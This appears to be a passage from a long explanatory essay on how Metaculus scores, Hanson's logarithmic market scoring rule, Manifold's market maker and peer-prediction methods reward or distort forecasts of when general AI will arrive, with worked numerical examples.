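The FAQ illustrates this with a yes/no question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster predicts 40% on the second day, raises it to 70% on the third and raises it again to 80% on the fifth. The 70% forecast remains in effect on the fourth day, so it is scored that day too. The daily scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

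Metaculus averages scores over time, rather than scoring everyone's forecast at a single moment, because it wants to give readers up-to-date probabilities. Under averaging, forecasters who update promptly earn better scores for more of the time.

### Why an early resolution has to shrink the score

Averaging creates a problem when a question can end early. The FAQ's example is "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" This question can resolve Yes as soon as a landing happens, but it can't resolve No until 2030.

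To see what goes wrong, suppose that the question stays open for four years and that the only chance of a landing comes at the end of the first. A forecaster puts that chance at 20%. If Metaculus averaged only over the time before resolution, the first year's forecast would make up the whole average after a landing, but only a quarter of it if no landing took place. Being right about a Yes would count four times as much as being right about a No. Under the log score, the best report for each outcome is proportional to its probability multiplied by the weight of its score, so the forecaster would do best by reporting

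(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

during the first year, and would then drop to zero once the chance had passed.

Metaculus removes this advantage through what it calls score truncation: it always averages over the full four years, with a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close. The first year's forecast then makes up a quarter of the average whatever happens, and 20% is again the best report. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day as a separate question. The total score is proper if the days' weights are fixed in advance, such as when they are all equal, and improper if the weights depend on the outcome.

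Metaculus also gives a numerical example in which Alex sees a 20% chance that a performance review this week will cost him his job. If he keeps it, he sees a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. His honest forecast of losing the job this year is therefore 24% this week and 5% afterwards. The table compares his expected Baseline score for forecasting honestly with his expected score for entering 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

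| How Metaculus averages | Honest forecasts | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Only up to the resolution | +36 | +68 |
| Over the whole year, with zeros after the resolution | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, a week of feigned certainty would nearly double his expected score.

The same thing would happen with dates. Suppose Nadia thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive in November 2028 or November 2036, about 8 and 16 years after the question opened. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution, her current forecast would count about twice as much if AI came in 2028 as in 2036, so she would do best by giving the earlier date 66% instead of the 50% she believes.

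The FAQ states the truncation rule for all questions and makes no exception for dates. In a very similar case, a question on when the number of working satellites in orbit would exceed 5,000 included a clause that moved its closing date back to the day of the decisive launch, so forecasters would not have received the zeros. Metaculus now describes the clause as inappropriate because the closing date depended on the answer, and its policy is to ignore such clauses. The truncation rule should therefore apply to the general AI question too.

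### Ten points for a perfect forecast

The general AI question opened on 23 August 2020 and closes 179.3 years later, on 24 December 2199. Metaculus doesn't publish what a forecaster could earn on it, but its rules are enough to work this out.

If the question resolved on 8 November 2030, it would have been open for 10.2 years, or 5.7% of its scheduled life, and the other 94.3% would count as zero. A forecaster who entered the sharpest permitted peak on the right date on opening day, and never moved it, would score about 10, whether the maximum is the best possible +183 or the +180 that seems to apply to this question. By November 2023, users had averaged +13 on resolved continuous questions, so a perfect forecast of general AI would score below that average.

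Nadia joined six years late. Her +147 would count only for the four years from November 2026 to November 2030, which are 2.2% of the question's duration, so her final Baseline score would be 3.3. Her Peer score of +58 would shrink to 1.3. Someone who gave November 2030 the lowest density the rules allow over the same four years would lose only about 5 points.

An earlier arrival would lower the maximum score further. The weakly general AI question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. If it resolved at the start of 2027, even a perfect forecaster would get only 7 points. However, the distant closing date lets people who expect AI in the twenty-second century forecast a date instead of putting nearly all their probability after the question closes. A question that closed in 2040 would give more points for the same forecast of 2030, because the 10.2 years would make up about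 half of its life, but readers could not see which later dates the sceptics expect.

### Someone who forecasts once and never returns

Metaculus's advice to enter exactly what you believe is right for people who keep their forecasts up to date, but not quite right for someone who enters one forecast and leaves it.

Suppose that Nadia gives equal probability to arrival after two years and after ten, and that she will never visit the site again. If AI arrives after two years, her forecast will have stood for two years, and if it arrives after ten, for ten. Her score for the later date therefore has five times the weight. Writing p for her belief in a date, q for the density she enters and w for the time she would have to wait, her expected score depends on her report only through the sum of

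p × w × ln q

over all dates. As with the log score itself, this sum is largest when q is proportional to the number multiplying the logarithm, which here is p × w. Her best report is proportional to belief times waiting time. With equal beliefs and waiting times of 2 and 10 years, that means 2/12 and 10/12, or 17% for the earlier date and 83% for the later one.

Because she has to give a single forecast for both periods, the 83% is an average of her honest forecasts for each, weighted by the period's expected length. For the first two years, she would honestly give each date 50%. If AI hasn't arrived by then, only the later date is left, and she would give it 100% for the remaining eight years. The first period is certain to last two years. The second has a one-half chance of occurring and would last eight years, so its expected length is four years. The average of 50% and 100%, weighted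 by two and four, is 83%.

The distortion disappears for a forecaster who updates continually, because each report stands only for an instant and carries the same weight whichever future date AI arrives on. Occasional updates remove most of the problem, because only dates that might come before the next update are affected. If Nadia returns every year, her forecast stands for exactly one year whether AI arrives after two years or after ten, and she should report 50% for each. If she returns only after five years, her best report is 2/7 (about 29%) for the earlier date and 5/7 (about 71%) for the later one.

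Automatic withdrawal also limits the effect. Metaculus withdraws a forecast that its owner hasn't updated or confirmed for 10% of the question's life, unless the owner has chosen a different percentage in the account settings. On a question that runs for a year, this happens after about five weeks. On the general AI question it takes almost 18 years, so Nadia's forecast from November 2026 would stand until October 2044. Her forecast would gain no more weight if AI arrived later than that. If she gave equal probability to arrival after 2 and after 50 years, her best report for the earlier date would be 10%, compared with 4% if her forecast were never withdrawn.

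Someone who shares the crowd's October forecast and plans never to return would do best by cutting the 25% for the period before March 2028 to about 3%, and raising the 25% for the period after October 2036 to between 49% and 63%. Anyone who took this forecast at face value would think the forecaster was a sceptic. These figures use the middle of each of the first three quarters of the distribution as a rough waiting time.

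Probably few people do this on purpose. In the example with two dates, entering 17% and 83% instead of the honest 50% and 50% raises Nadia's expected final score by 0.4 points, and few people would work out the formula for so small a gain. They wouldn't learn about it from the FAQ's mathematical example either, because Alex revises his forecast after the first week.

Dropping truncation would solve the problem for someone who forecast on the opening day and never updated, because that one forecast would make up the entire average whatever the date. But forecasters who do update, whose forecasts Metaculus most wants, would again have an incentive to exaggerate the probability of early dates.

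### Scoring a forecast at a fixed moment

Metaculus acknowledges a related problem, that people with good judgement but little time score poorly because their forecasts become outdated. As one remedy, it proposed counting only the forecast each person had standing at a set moment early in a question's life. It now offers something similar, called spot scores. A spot score is not averaged over time, so a one-off forecast has the same weight whenever AI arrives, and the best strategy is to report honestly.

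Spot scores are of little use for the general AI question, because its Metaculus page sets the spot scoring time at 25 August 2020, two days after the question opened. Nearly everyone who has forecast on it since then had not yet made a forecast at that time. Metaculus also suggested scoring the forecasts that stand when 10% of a question's life has passed. For this question, that would be in July 2038, more than seven years after the median date the crowd forecasts.

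Whatever the chosen moment, a forecaster would still have to wait for the event before getting a score. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, developed a way to evaluate forecasts of an event's timing before it happens. The evaluator picks a date and scores each forecast against the time of the event or the evaluation date, whichever comes first. They prove that a strictly proper scoring rule still rewards truthful forecasts after this change. With a log score, Nadia would get the logarithm of her probability density at the arrival date if AI had arrived by the evaluation date. Otherwise, she would get the logarithm of the total probability she had given to later dates.

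If Metaculus scored her forecast this way after five years, her beliefs about arrival after two years and after ten would carry equal weight, and she would do best by entering 50% for each. Metaculus already does much the same at the end of 2199, when it scores the total probability assigned to all later dates. Scoring in 2031 would give forecasters a result within their careers, but it couldn't yet distinguish someone who expected AI in 2035 from someone who expected it in 2135.

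### Old forecasts in the Community Prediction

Metaculus does not pay people for moving the Community Prediction, which is a weighted median of each person's most recent forecast. The weights depend on the order in which people made these forecasts. Metaculus designed them so that the median would respond to large changes of opinion but stay fairly insensitive to outliers.

The Community Prediction usually has a positive Peer score, even though the average forecaster's score is zero. A Peer score uses the average logarithm of the other forecasts, so it compares a forecast with their geometric mean. One very low forecast can pull that mean down. In the example with three forecasters, the median probability for 2030 is 5% and the geometric mean is 4.6%. The gap can be much wider with hundreds of forecasters, some of whom gave the right date almost no probability.

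When a forecast lapses, it stops earning points and drops out of the Community Prediction, which helps keep the prediction current on short questions. But on the general AI question, a forecast from August 2020 can stay in the calculation until the summer of 2038, though newer forecasts carry more weight. Metaculus emails the forecaster a reminder only when the withdrawal is approaching. Some of the 1,900 people behind the October median may therefore have made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and may not have reconsidered them since.

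Users can click once to confirm that they still believe an old forecast. Before automatic withdrawal existed, Metaculus noted that confirming a forecast had no effect on the user's own score and only gave the forecast more weight in the aggregate. Confirming now also restarts the countdown to withdrawal, but that benefit is distant on a question with an 18-year limit.

### What Nadia gains by taking part

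If Nadia enters a forecast and plans to keep revising it, she can't raise her expected score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. But she has much less reason to make the forecast at all.

Each year counts for 1/179 of the average, so even a perfect forecast adds only one point a year. Nadia's forecast adds 0.8. Suppose she spends a week reading about AI and then doubles the density on what turns out to be the right date. Her score at each instant rises by 35 points, but her final score rises by only 0.2 for each year the better forecast stands. A well-founded 80% forecast on a yes/no question that runs for its full term has an expected score of 28, and she could answer several of those questions in the same week.

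Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported an objection from the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo to the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. They agreed that the system was proper, but complained that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to forecast and how much effort to make. On many questions a user could gain points even with a forecast that turned out to be as wrong as possible, so the quickest way to collect points was to guess on every question. The Baseline score has removed those free points, since a flat forecast earns nothing. It still doesn't reward people more for working on the questions that matter most, and it rewards them less for work on general AI than on almost anything else.

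Truncation shrinks everyone's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of forecasters on this question, and points have no fixed value anyway. But the small scores matter when Metaculus combines them with scores from other questions. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site groups questions of similar duration when it awards medals for accuracy, in periods of one, two, five, ten and more years. A good forecast on a question with a 179-year schedule is therefore unlikely to help Nadia in the yearly rankings. Metaculus ranks users by the sum of their Baseline scores and, separately, by their average Peer score. This question would add 3.3 points to Nadia's Baseline total. If her Peer scores averaged +20 on 40 other questions in the same ranking, adding her 1.3 from this question would lower a simple average to 19.5, even though she comfortably beat Omar and Priya. Metaculus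 has proposed weighting each question by how long a user's forecast stood, which would leave her average at almost exactly 20.

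## How market prices and Manifold's markets turn bets into forecasts

Metaculus pays Nadia nothing for moving the Community Prediction. In a prediction market, she can buy or sell until the price matches her own estimate. If she is right, she makes money from the traders who disagreed with her, or from a sponsor paying for a better forecast.

### The case for trading

The economist Robin Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, argues for rewarding forecasters this way. A trader who spots an error in the price can profit by correcting it, without having to persuade anyone or build a record first. Nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are. People choose the questions they think they understand best, and those who overrate themselves lose money. Traders can show how confident they are by how much they bet. Someone who has read one article about AI might risk $5,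 while someone who has studied the question for a year might risk $5,000. Metaculus's median would give these two people's forecasts equal weight if they were equally recent.

Trading also combines many opinions into a single forecast, which is hard to do with a formula. One reasonable condition is that if every forecaster thinks two events are independent, the combined forecast should treat them as independent too. Another is that the result should be the same whether people take account of new evidence before or after their forecasts are combined. Hanson reports that the only way to meet both conditions is to adopt one person's forecast and ignore the rest. Traders can avoid this problem because they see each other's bets and can change their minds.

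Early prediction markets did well against polls and official forecasts. Prices on the Iowa Electronic Market, where people bet on US presidential elections, were more accurate than major opinion polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. Markets among Hewlett-Packard employees beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight, even though the official forecasters made their predictions later and knew the market prices. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) cites a larger comparison of the Iowa prices with 964 polls from five elections, in which the market came closer to the result 74% of the time. But elections and printer sales have known dates and undisputed results. Hanson assumes that somebody can eventually verify the answer with little controversy, which is a bigger assumption for general AI.

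Markets also need people on both sides. Suppose Nadia is the only person who has studied a question, and everyone else knows they know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against her, so an ordinary market can't draw out her information. Even well-informed people have reason to hesitate. If Omar offers to sell Nadia a ticket for 30 cents, she should ask what he knows, because every dollar one of them gains comes from the other. Two rational people who want only the money, and have no risk to insure against, shouldn't trade at all. Many people trade anyway, perhaps out of irrationality or to show off their expertise, but a sponsor can't count on that for an obscure question about AI.

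A scoring rule has neither problem, because the website pays Nadia whether or not anyone disagrees with her. Hanson solved both problems by turning a scoring rule into a market.

### A chain of log scores

Hanson's market scoring rule keeps a single current probability, which anyone can change at any time. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the old one. With the log score, the trader's reward is

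b × (ln(new probability of what happened) − ln(old probability of what happened))

where b is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses. The reward can be negative, so traders have to deposit their largest possible loss in advance.

Nadia can't affect the old probability, so subtracting its score doesn't change what she should report. The same is true of subtracting other users' scores in Metaculus's Peer score. If she trades only once, has enough money and doesn't mind risk, she does best by moving the market's probability to her own.

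Suppose a sponsor opens a market on whether general AI will arrive before 2030, with a starting probability of 50% and b set at $100. Omar, Nadia and Priya each change the probability once.

| Trader | Change | Reward if Yes | Reward if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 50% to 30% | −$51.08 | +$33.65 |
| Nadia | 30% to 40% | +$28.77 | −$15.42 |
| Priya | 40% to 50% | +$22.31 | −$18.23 |
| Total | 50% to 50% | $0 | $0 |

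Each trader covers the payment owed to the previous one, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last probabilities. Because Priya returned the price to where it began, the sponsor has learned nothing on balance and pays nothing. If she had raised it to 60% instead, the sponsor would pay $18.23 if general AI arrived before 2030 and receive $22.31 if it didn't.

Nadia's trade gains 0.288b if the answer is Yes and loses 0.154b if it is No. With a belief of p, she makes money on average if

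0.288p > 0.154(1 − p)

which means that p has to exceed about 34.9%. If she believes 40%, she can expect to make $2.26. Someone who believes 35% would also come out ahead by moving the price to 40%, but only by about 5 cents, compared with 58 cents for stopping at 35%. The rule therefore gives traders a reason to stop at their true belief, although the amounts are small, as they were when Nadia misreported on a scoring website.

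### Selling shares in the outcome

Most traders would rather think about prices than logarithms, and the same rule can take the form of a shop that sells shares. A YES share pays $1 if general AI arrives before 2030, and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. The shop keeps count of how many shares of each kind it has sold, q(yes) and q(no), and calculates a total cost:

C = b ln(e^(q(yes)/b) + e^(q(no)/b))

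Each buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of one more YES share, for a very small purchase, is

price of YES = e^(q(yes)/b) / (e^(q(yes)/b) + e^(q(no)/b))

and the two prices always add up to $1. Taking the logarithm of the price and multiplying by b gives

b ln(price of YES) = q(yes) − C.

When somebody buys YES shares, the right-hand side rises by the number of shares minus the money paid for them, which is the buyer's profit if the answer is Yes. This profit therefore equals the change in the log score. The same reasoning works for No. In the example, Nadia pays $15.42 for 44.18 YES shares. The first costs her about 30 cents and the last about 40 cents. The average is 34.9 cents, so her break-even probability is 34.9%.

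The cost function also limits what the sponsor can lose. With n possible answers and no shares sold, C equals b ln n, so the sponsor has collected C − b ln n by the time the question resolves. The sponsor then owes $1 for each share of the winning answer. C is at least the number of those shares, because they contribute one of the terms inside the logarithm. The sponsor therefore can't lose more than b ln n, however many people trade. With b at $100, the limit is $69.31 for a yes/no question and $322 for a question with 25 yearly answers. A larger b makes the price harder to move and gives traders more to gain, but it raises the limit in proportion. With b at $1,000, Nadia's trade would cost $154 and the sponsor could lose up to $693.

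A sponsor who already has an opinion can save money by opening the market at her own probability. If she thinks the probability is 30% and opens there, even a market that ends up certain of the right answer will cost her only $61 on average, compared with $69 if she had opened at 50%. But her largest possible loss rises to $120.

The logarithmic version has another advantage for questions about AI, which often depend on other events. Traders could bet on whether general AI will arrive before 2030 if governments agree to a pause, and the bet would be cancelled if they don't. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that such a bet leaves the price of the pause itself unchanged, and that with three or more possible outcomes only the logarithmic rule has this property. For a given b, covering every combination of events also costs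 the sponsor no more than covering each event separately. However, the calculations can become too large for a computer when there are many events.

### Making a profit before AI arrives

Traders can make money before a question resolves by selling their shares. Suppose Nadia buys her 44.18 shares and another trader later raises the price to 60%. She can sell the shares back for $24.12, a profit of $8.70 whether or not general AI arrives before 2030.

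Early profits are a strong reason to trade on distant events, but they depend on what other traders do. Nadia would have made the same $8.70 if the later buyer had been mistaken. She may therefore do better predicting next month's headlines, and how people will react to them, than working out when general AI will arrive. Her sale also pushes the price down from 60% to 49%, even if she hasn't changed her mind. Manifold's tips for traders include reacting to news quickly and buying low and selling high.

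### Manifold's market maker

Manifold also uses an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of a trade, but with a different formula. The program keeps a pool of YES and NO shares for each yes/no question. Manifold's *Maniswap* first describes a simpler version of the design, borrowed from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. If the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, this version keeps y × n constant and sets the price of YES at n/(y + n).

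Suppose the pool holds 3 YES shares and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6 and the price is 40%. A trader pays one unit of mana (M1) for YES shares. The market maker turns the M1 into one YES and one NO share, which together pay M1 whatever the outcome, and adds them to the pool. The pool now holds 4 YES and 3 NO, with a product of 12. To bring the product back to 6, the market maker gives the trader 2 YES shares, leaving 2 YES and 3 NO. The trader has paid an average of M0.50 a share, and the price has risen to 60%.

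This simple version wastes money on any question that doesn't start at 50%. Someone who puts up M100 for a market at 33% can make 100 YES and 100 NO shares, but the pool has to hold twice as many YES shares as NO shares to produce that price, so 50 NO shares lie idle. Manifold fixed this with weights. Manifold's documentation for programmers gives the rule for yes/no markets as

y^p × n^(1−p) = k

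where k stays constant during a trade and the price of YES is pn/(pn + (1 − p)y). The weight p starts as the probability that the market's creator chose, and Manifold adjusts it when someone adds more mana to the pool. According to Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022), the company adopted the design in March 2022 after a suggestion from a user.

With p at 0.3, a creator can put all 100 YES and 100 NO shares into a market that opens at 30%. If Nadia raises the price to 40%, she pays M14.17 for 40.78 YES shares, before any fees. She gains M26.60 if the answer is Yes and loses M14.17 if it is No, so she expects to break even if she puts the chance of Yes at 34.8%. Hanson's rule with b at 100 gives almost the same trade.

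The incentive to be honest is the same too. Nadia's profit is whatever the pool loses, which is the fall in YES shares if the answer is Yes and the fall in NO shares if it is No. If her belief is q, she therefore wants to leave the pool with the smallest possible value of

q × y + (1 − q) × n.

Of all the pools the formula allows, the one with the smallest value has a price of exactly q. Manifold's market maker therefore amounts to another chain of proper scores, with a different score instead of the logarithmic one.

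The creator can lose at most the M100 in the pool. After Nadia's trade the pool holds 73.40 YES and 114.17 NO shares, and how much the creator gets back depends on which kind wins. People who add mana to a market are paying for information, as Hanson's sponsor does, and Manifold warns them that they should always expect to lose some of that mana.

Nobody can convert mana into cash, so these sums matter only to people who care about mana. Manifold says its traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progress.

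### Limit orders

Traders can also bet against each other directly. A limit order is an offer to buy at a stated probability. It stays open until other traders accept it or its owner cancels it. Manifold fills each new trade from these orders first and uses the market maker for the rest.

Suppose Omar thinks general AI has at most a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. He offers to spend M280 on NO shares at a probability of 30%, where each share costs M0.70, so his order covers 400 shares. Anyone who tries to push the price above 30% first has to buy 400 YES shares from him for M120. If he raised the order to M10,000, other traders would have to spend nearly M4,300 to get past it. A price that hasn't moved for a month may therefore reflect broad agreement or one person's large order.

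Large orders are risky for whoever places them. If a laboratory announces a breakthrough while Omar is asleep, the first trader to see the news can buy all of his shares at the old price. *Making limit orders safe from breaking news* (2025), a post on Manifold, calls this a serious problem because Manifold can't supply enough mana for every market and needs users to bet against one another.

### Questions with more than two answers

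A question about a date needs many possible answers. If exactly one of them can be right, their prices should add up to 100%. Otherwise traders can make an easy profit, as the lecture notes *CS269I* explain for a pair of contracts. For example, if shares in every possible year together cost M0.95, a trader could buy one of each and be certain of receiving M1.

Manifold gives each answer in an ordinary multiple-choice market its own pool and automatically balances the prices. If Nadia bets on 2030, its price rises and the prices of the other years fall, so she doesn't have to bet against each of them separately. In a second kind of market, which Manifold calls a set, several answers can be right, so their prices can add up to any amount.

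Sponsors get less for their mana on these questions. According to *Manifold should do anything other than throwing away excess shares* (2025), a user's post, the weight p stays at 0.5 for every answer, so shares are again left over. In the post's example, three answers stand at 80%, 10% and 10%, and someone adds M1,000 to the market. The pool's value rises by only M377, because Manifold discards 778 YES shares in the leading answer. The user proposed that Manifold record such shares and pay them out later. Until Manifold changes this, sponsors who want better forecasts of AI dates get more for their mana by adding it at the start, before traders have moved the prices apart.

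### "AGI When?"

Manifold's *AGI When?* is a market on the year in which an AI system will first be able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from people. About 1,100 people have traded a total of about M1.1 million in it. The market has a separate answer for each year up to 2049, and a share in the right year pays M1. The price of each answer is the market's probability for that year, so the prices together give a distribution over years.

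The last answer caused confusion. One trader had bet heavily on dates after 2025, then realised those bets might lose everything if AGI arrived in 2051. Other traders answered that the market would resolve to 2049 if nothing had happened by the end of 2048, and the prices suggested that people were already treating 2049 as "2049 or later". Under that rule, a sceptic who expects AGI in 2100 can collect in 2049 instead of waiting for AGI.

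The headline on the page, such as "2036 expected", is a mean. When the headline was 2031, one trader noticed that the answers for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. But counting every late date as 2049 makes the mean too early. If the last answer has 3% of the probability and stands for dates that average 2100, the headline is about a year and a half too early.

Saved copies of the page from 2025 and 2026 show headlines ranging from 2031 to 2046. Two copies saved on the same day in March 2026 show 2036 and 2038. The copies don't establish a trend, because the one showing 2046 lacks comments that appear in a copy saved two months earlier, so it may show older prices. A reader who wants to know what traders think would do better to find the median from the prices of the individual years.

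### Contracts for real money

Traders can bet real money on announcements of AGI. *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing on the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, offers contracts that pay if any company officially announces by a certain date that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, so a claim to be "near-AGI" or to have an "AGI-like" system doesn't count. In June 2026 the prices were 64% for an announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays only if OpenAI makes the announcement. Its prices in April 2026 were 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

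Neither listing gives a trading volume, so the prices may rest on very little money. The first set puts the chance of an announcement at 7% in 2029 and only 2% in 2030, which is hard to explain as a considered view of AI progress. The contracts also pay out on an announcement, which a company can make whenever it likes. On a rough reading, Metaculus's October forecast puts the chance of a Yes on its general AI question before 2029 at 32%, half the price of the announcement contract. Traders and forecasters could produce both numbers even if they agreed about the technology.

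The contract on any company bars people who hold important non-public information from trading. An employee who knows that her company is about to announce AGI could correct the price more than anyone else, so the ban may keep some information out of the market. But it also protects other traders, some of whom might stay away if they had to trade against her.

Maresca names Kalshi and Polymarket as the two largest prediction markets. Both now pay interest on open positions, which makes it less costly to hold a bet for years.

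### Budgets and risk

Nadia moves the price all the way to her belief only if she has enough money and doesn't mind the risk. She needs $15.42 to move Hanson's example market from 30% to 40%. With $10, she can raise it only to 36.7%.

Risk aversion can stop her earlier. Suppose she believes the probability is 40%, has $50 in total and values money logarithmically, so doubling her wealth is worth the same to her whether she starts with $50 or $5,000. Her best trade takes the price to only about 33%. Another trader who shares her view can push it further, but if the others are all equally cautious or have already spent what they can afford, the price will stay below the probability any of them believes. Hanson accepts this and describes the market as settling when nobody wants to take on more risk without new information.

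A trade therefore shows only whether the trader's probability was above or below the trade's average price, assuming the trader was betting to make money on the eventual answer. If the price is 33%, the last trader didn't necessarily believe 33%. On Metaculus, by contrast, a reader can at least take each forecast as a statement of someone's probability.

### Bluffing and waiting

The proof that honesty is Nadia's best strategy also assumes that she trades only once. If she can trade again later, she may gain by misleading other traders first.

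Suppose the price is 30% with b at $100, and Nadia has seen test results that lead her to believe the probability is 50%. An honest trade from 30% to 50% would earn her $8.72 on average. Instead she lowers the price to 20%. Omar, who respects her judgement, assumes that she has seen bad results and lowers it to 10%. Nadia then raises it to 50%. Her two trades together gain $120.40 if the answer is Yes and lose $45.43 if it is No, for an average gain of $37.49, more than four times what the honest trade would have earned.

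If Omar ignores the bluff and the price is still at 20% when she returns, she can raise it to 50% and get the same result as if she had traded honestly. But if another trader raises it to 50% first, she is left with an expected loss of $13.60. A bluff is therefore riskier in a busy market, where other people may share her information, than in a small one where traders watch a few respected names.

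Traders can also make more money by waiting, which keeps their information out of the price in the meantime. Suppose that the arrival of general AI now depends on a system passing two remaining tests. Nadia knows that it has passed the first, Omar knows whether it has passed the second, and anyone without inside knowledge of a test gives the system a 50% chance of passing it. The price starts at 25%. If Nadia trades at once, she moves it to 50% and can expect to gain $14.38. Omar then combines her information with his own and moves the price to 0% or 100%. If she waits, and Omar infers nothing from her waiting, he uses only his own information and moves the price to 50% or 0%. If he moves it to 50%, she knows that the system has passed both tests and can make $69.31. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth $34.66 on average.

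Waiting works in this case because each trader's information makes the other's more valuable. If Nadia and Omar had read the same test report, whoever traded second would gain nothing, so both would hurry to trade first. Yiling Chen and co-authors have studied both tactics in markets that use Hanson's rule, and whether the tactics work depends on how the traders' information is related. A scoring website that hides forecasts until a question closes gives people much less opportunity to mislead one another, but it also stops them from learning from each other.

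### Prices and average beliefs

Even when everyone trades honestly, the price may differ from the traders' average belief. Maresca describes a dispute among economists about this. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that the price reveals the average belief only roughly if traders disagree, take the price as given and care only about their average return.

Suppose ten traders have $100 each, and the price of a YES share is 30 cents. Three of them think the probability is higher than 30%, so they spend their $300 on YES and get 1,000 shares. The other seven think it is lower and spend their $700 on NO shares at 70 cents each, which also comes to 1,000 shares. Every YES share has a matching NO share, so the price stays at 30 cents.

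The price in this calculation doesn't depend on how far anyone's belief is from 30%. If the three optimists believe 90% and the seven pessimists believe 20%, the average belief is 41%. If the optimists believe 35% and the pessimists 5%, the average is 14%. The price is 30% in both cases, and it is consistent with any average belief between 9% and 51%. This range matters for AI dates because people disagree widely about them.

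Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied the same year that real traders don't bet everything. If the satisfaction people get from money grows with its logarithm, they bet more when the price is further from their belief, and the price equals the average belief weighted by each person's budget. Under this assumption, the ten traders would produce a price of 41% in the first case and 14% in the second. Their assumption is more plausible than Manski's for people betting a large share of their wealth, but less plausible for someone betting a few dollars, who has little reason to be cautious. Maresca thinks prediction markets have worked remarkably well in many fields, whatever the right theory of their prices.

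Under Wolfers and Zitzewitz's assumption, however, richer traders have more influence on the price. If each of the three optimists in the first case had $300 instead of $100, the price would be 59%. Defenders of trading see this as an advantage when people have grown rich by forecasting well. On Manifold, wealth only partly reflects good forecasting, because everyone starts with M1,000, users earn more by predicting every day or recruiting their friends, and anyone can buy mana with real money.

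## Rewarding forecasts before the answer is known

Nadia can sell her shares before general AI arrives, but only because other traders expect the market to pay out one day. Some questions about AI will settle decades after people answer them, and some never will. For instance, nobody will observe how much later general AI would have arrived under a pause that governments did not agree to. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasting tournaments have neglected questions about the effects of policies because organisers had no way to score the answers, although policy-makers often need those answers most.

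Their remedy, like several others, is to score each forecast against other people's forecasts. A website can do this within days, whether the question is about 2030 or 2130. But the guarantee of honesty is weaker. Under a proper scoring rule, Nadia does best by telling the truth whatever other forecasters say. When her pay depends on their reports, theorists usually prove only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that she can't gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest.

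### Peer prediction

Paying people for agreeing with each other can reward dishonest reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows why with a product that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its users and a bad one pleases 45%. Nadia tries it and is disappointed. She now thinks it is probably bad, but she still sees a 54% chance that the next user will like it. If a website paid her for matching the next review, she would claim to have liked it.

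Their method, peer prediction, turns Nadia's review into a forecast of another user's review. She only has to report whether she liked the product. The website then calculates the probability that another user will report liking it, which is 71% if Nadia says she did and 54% if she says she didn't. It gives her the log score of that probability against the other user's actual report. If she disliked the product, an honest review scores −0.69 on average and a false good one scores −0.75. Because the log score is proper, she expects the best score when the website uses the probability she really believes, which it does if her review is honest.

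The website can scale up all the scores to make careful work worthwhile, and add a constant so that nobody ends up owing money. With at least three users, it can also balance its budget by charging each user an amount equal to the score of another user whose result they can't affect.

But it has to know the 50%, 85% and 45% in advance, and its users have to accept the same figures. They also have to form their impressions independently, given the product's true quality, and care only about their average score. A shop with thousands of old reviews could estimate figures like these. A website asking about AI would need to know how often a forecaster sees encouraging evidence in worlds where general AI arrives by 2040, and how often in worlds where it doesn't, but nobody has records of that kind.

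The rule can also give useless reports higher scores than honest ones. If everyone in the example reports liking every product, each user always scores the logarithm of 71%, or −0.34, whereas users average −0.63 when everyone is honest. Always reporting "liked" is also an equilibrium, because a user who reports anything else while the others keep reporting "liked" scores worse.

### The Bayesian truth serum

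Drazen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that doesn't require the website to know any probabilities beforehand. Each person picks an answer and also predicts what share of the others will pick each answer. The method, called the Bayesian truth serum, then adds two scores:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share for that answer)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

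The information score rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, using the geometric mean of their predictions. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise, so it rewards people for honestly predicting the share of respondents who will give each answer.

Suppose a website asks whether general AI will arrive before 2040. Everyone agrees that the evidence is equally likely to lead 60% of forecasters or only 20% to think Yes. Someone whose evidence points to Yes takes it as a sign that the 60% case is more likely, and so predicts that 50% will answer Yes. Someone whose evidence points to No predicts 33%. The table gives the information scores when everybody else is honest.

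| Answer given | Score if 60% say Yes | Score if 20% say Yes | Average expected by someone who thinks Yes | Average expected by someone who thinks No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each person expects to do best by giving their real answer. People who think Yes treat their own opinion as evidence that Yes is common, so they expect the average prediction of how many people will answer Yes to be too low, because it includes the guesses of people who think No. People who think No expect it to be too high.

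If everyone answers Yes and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, so every score is zero. In the example, honest answers score higher than this on average if the prediction score is given a low enough weight. At half weight, the combined score for honest answers averages +0.08 for people who think Yes and +0.01 for people who think No.

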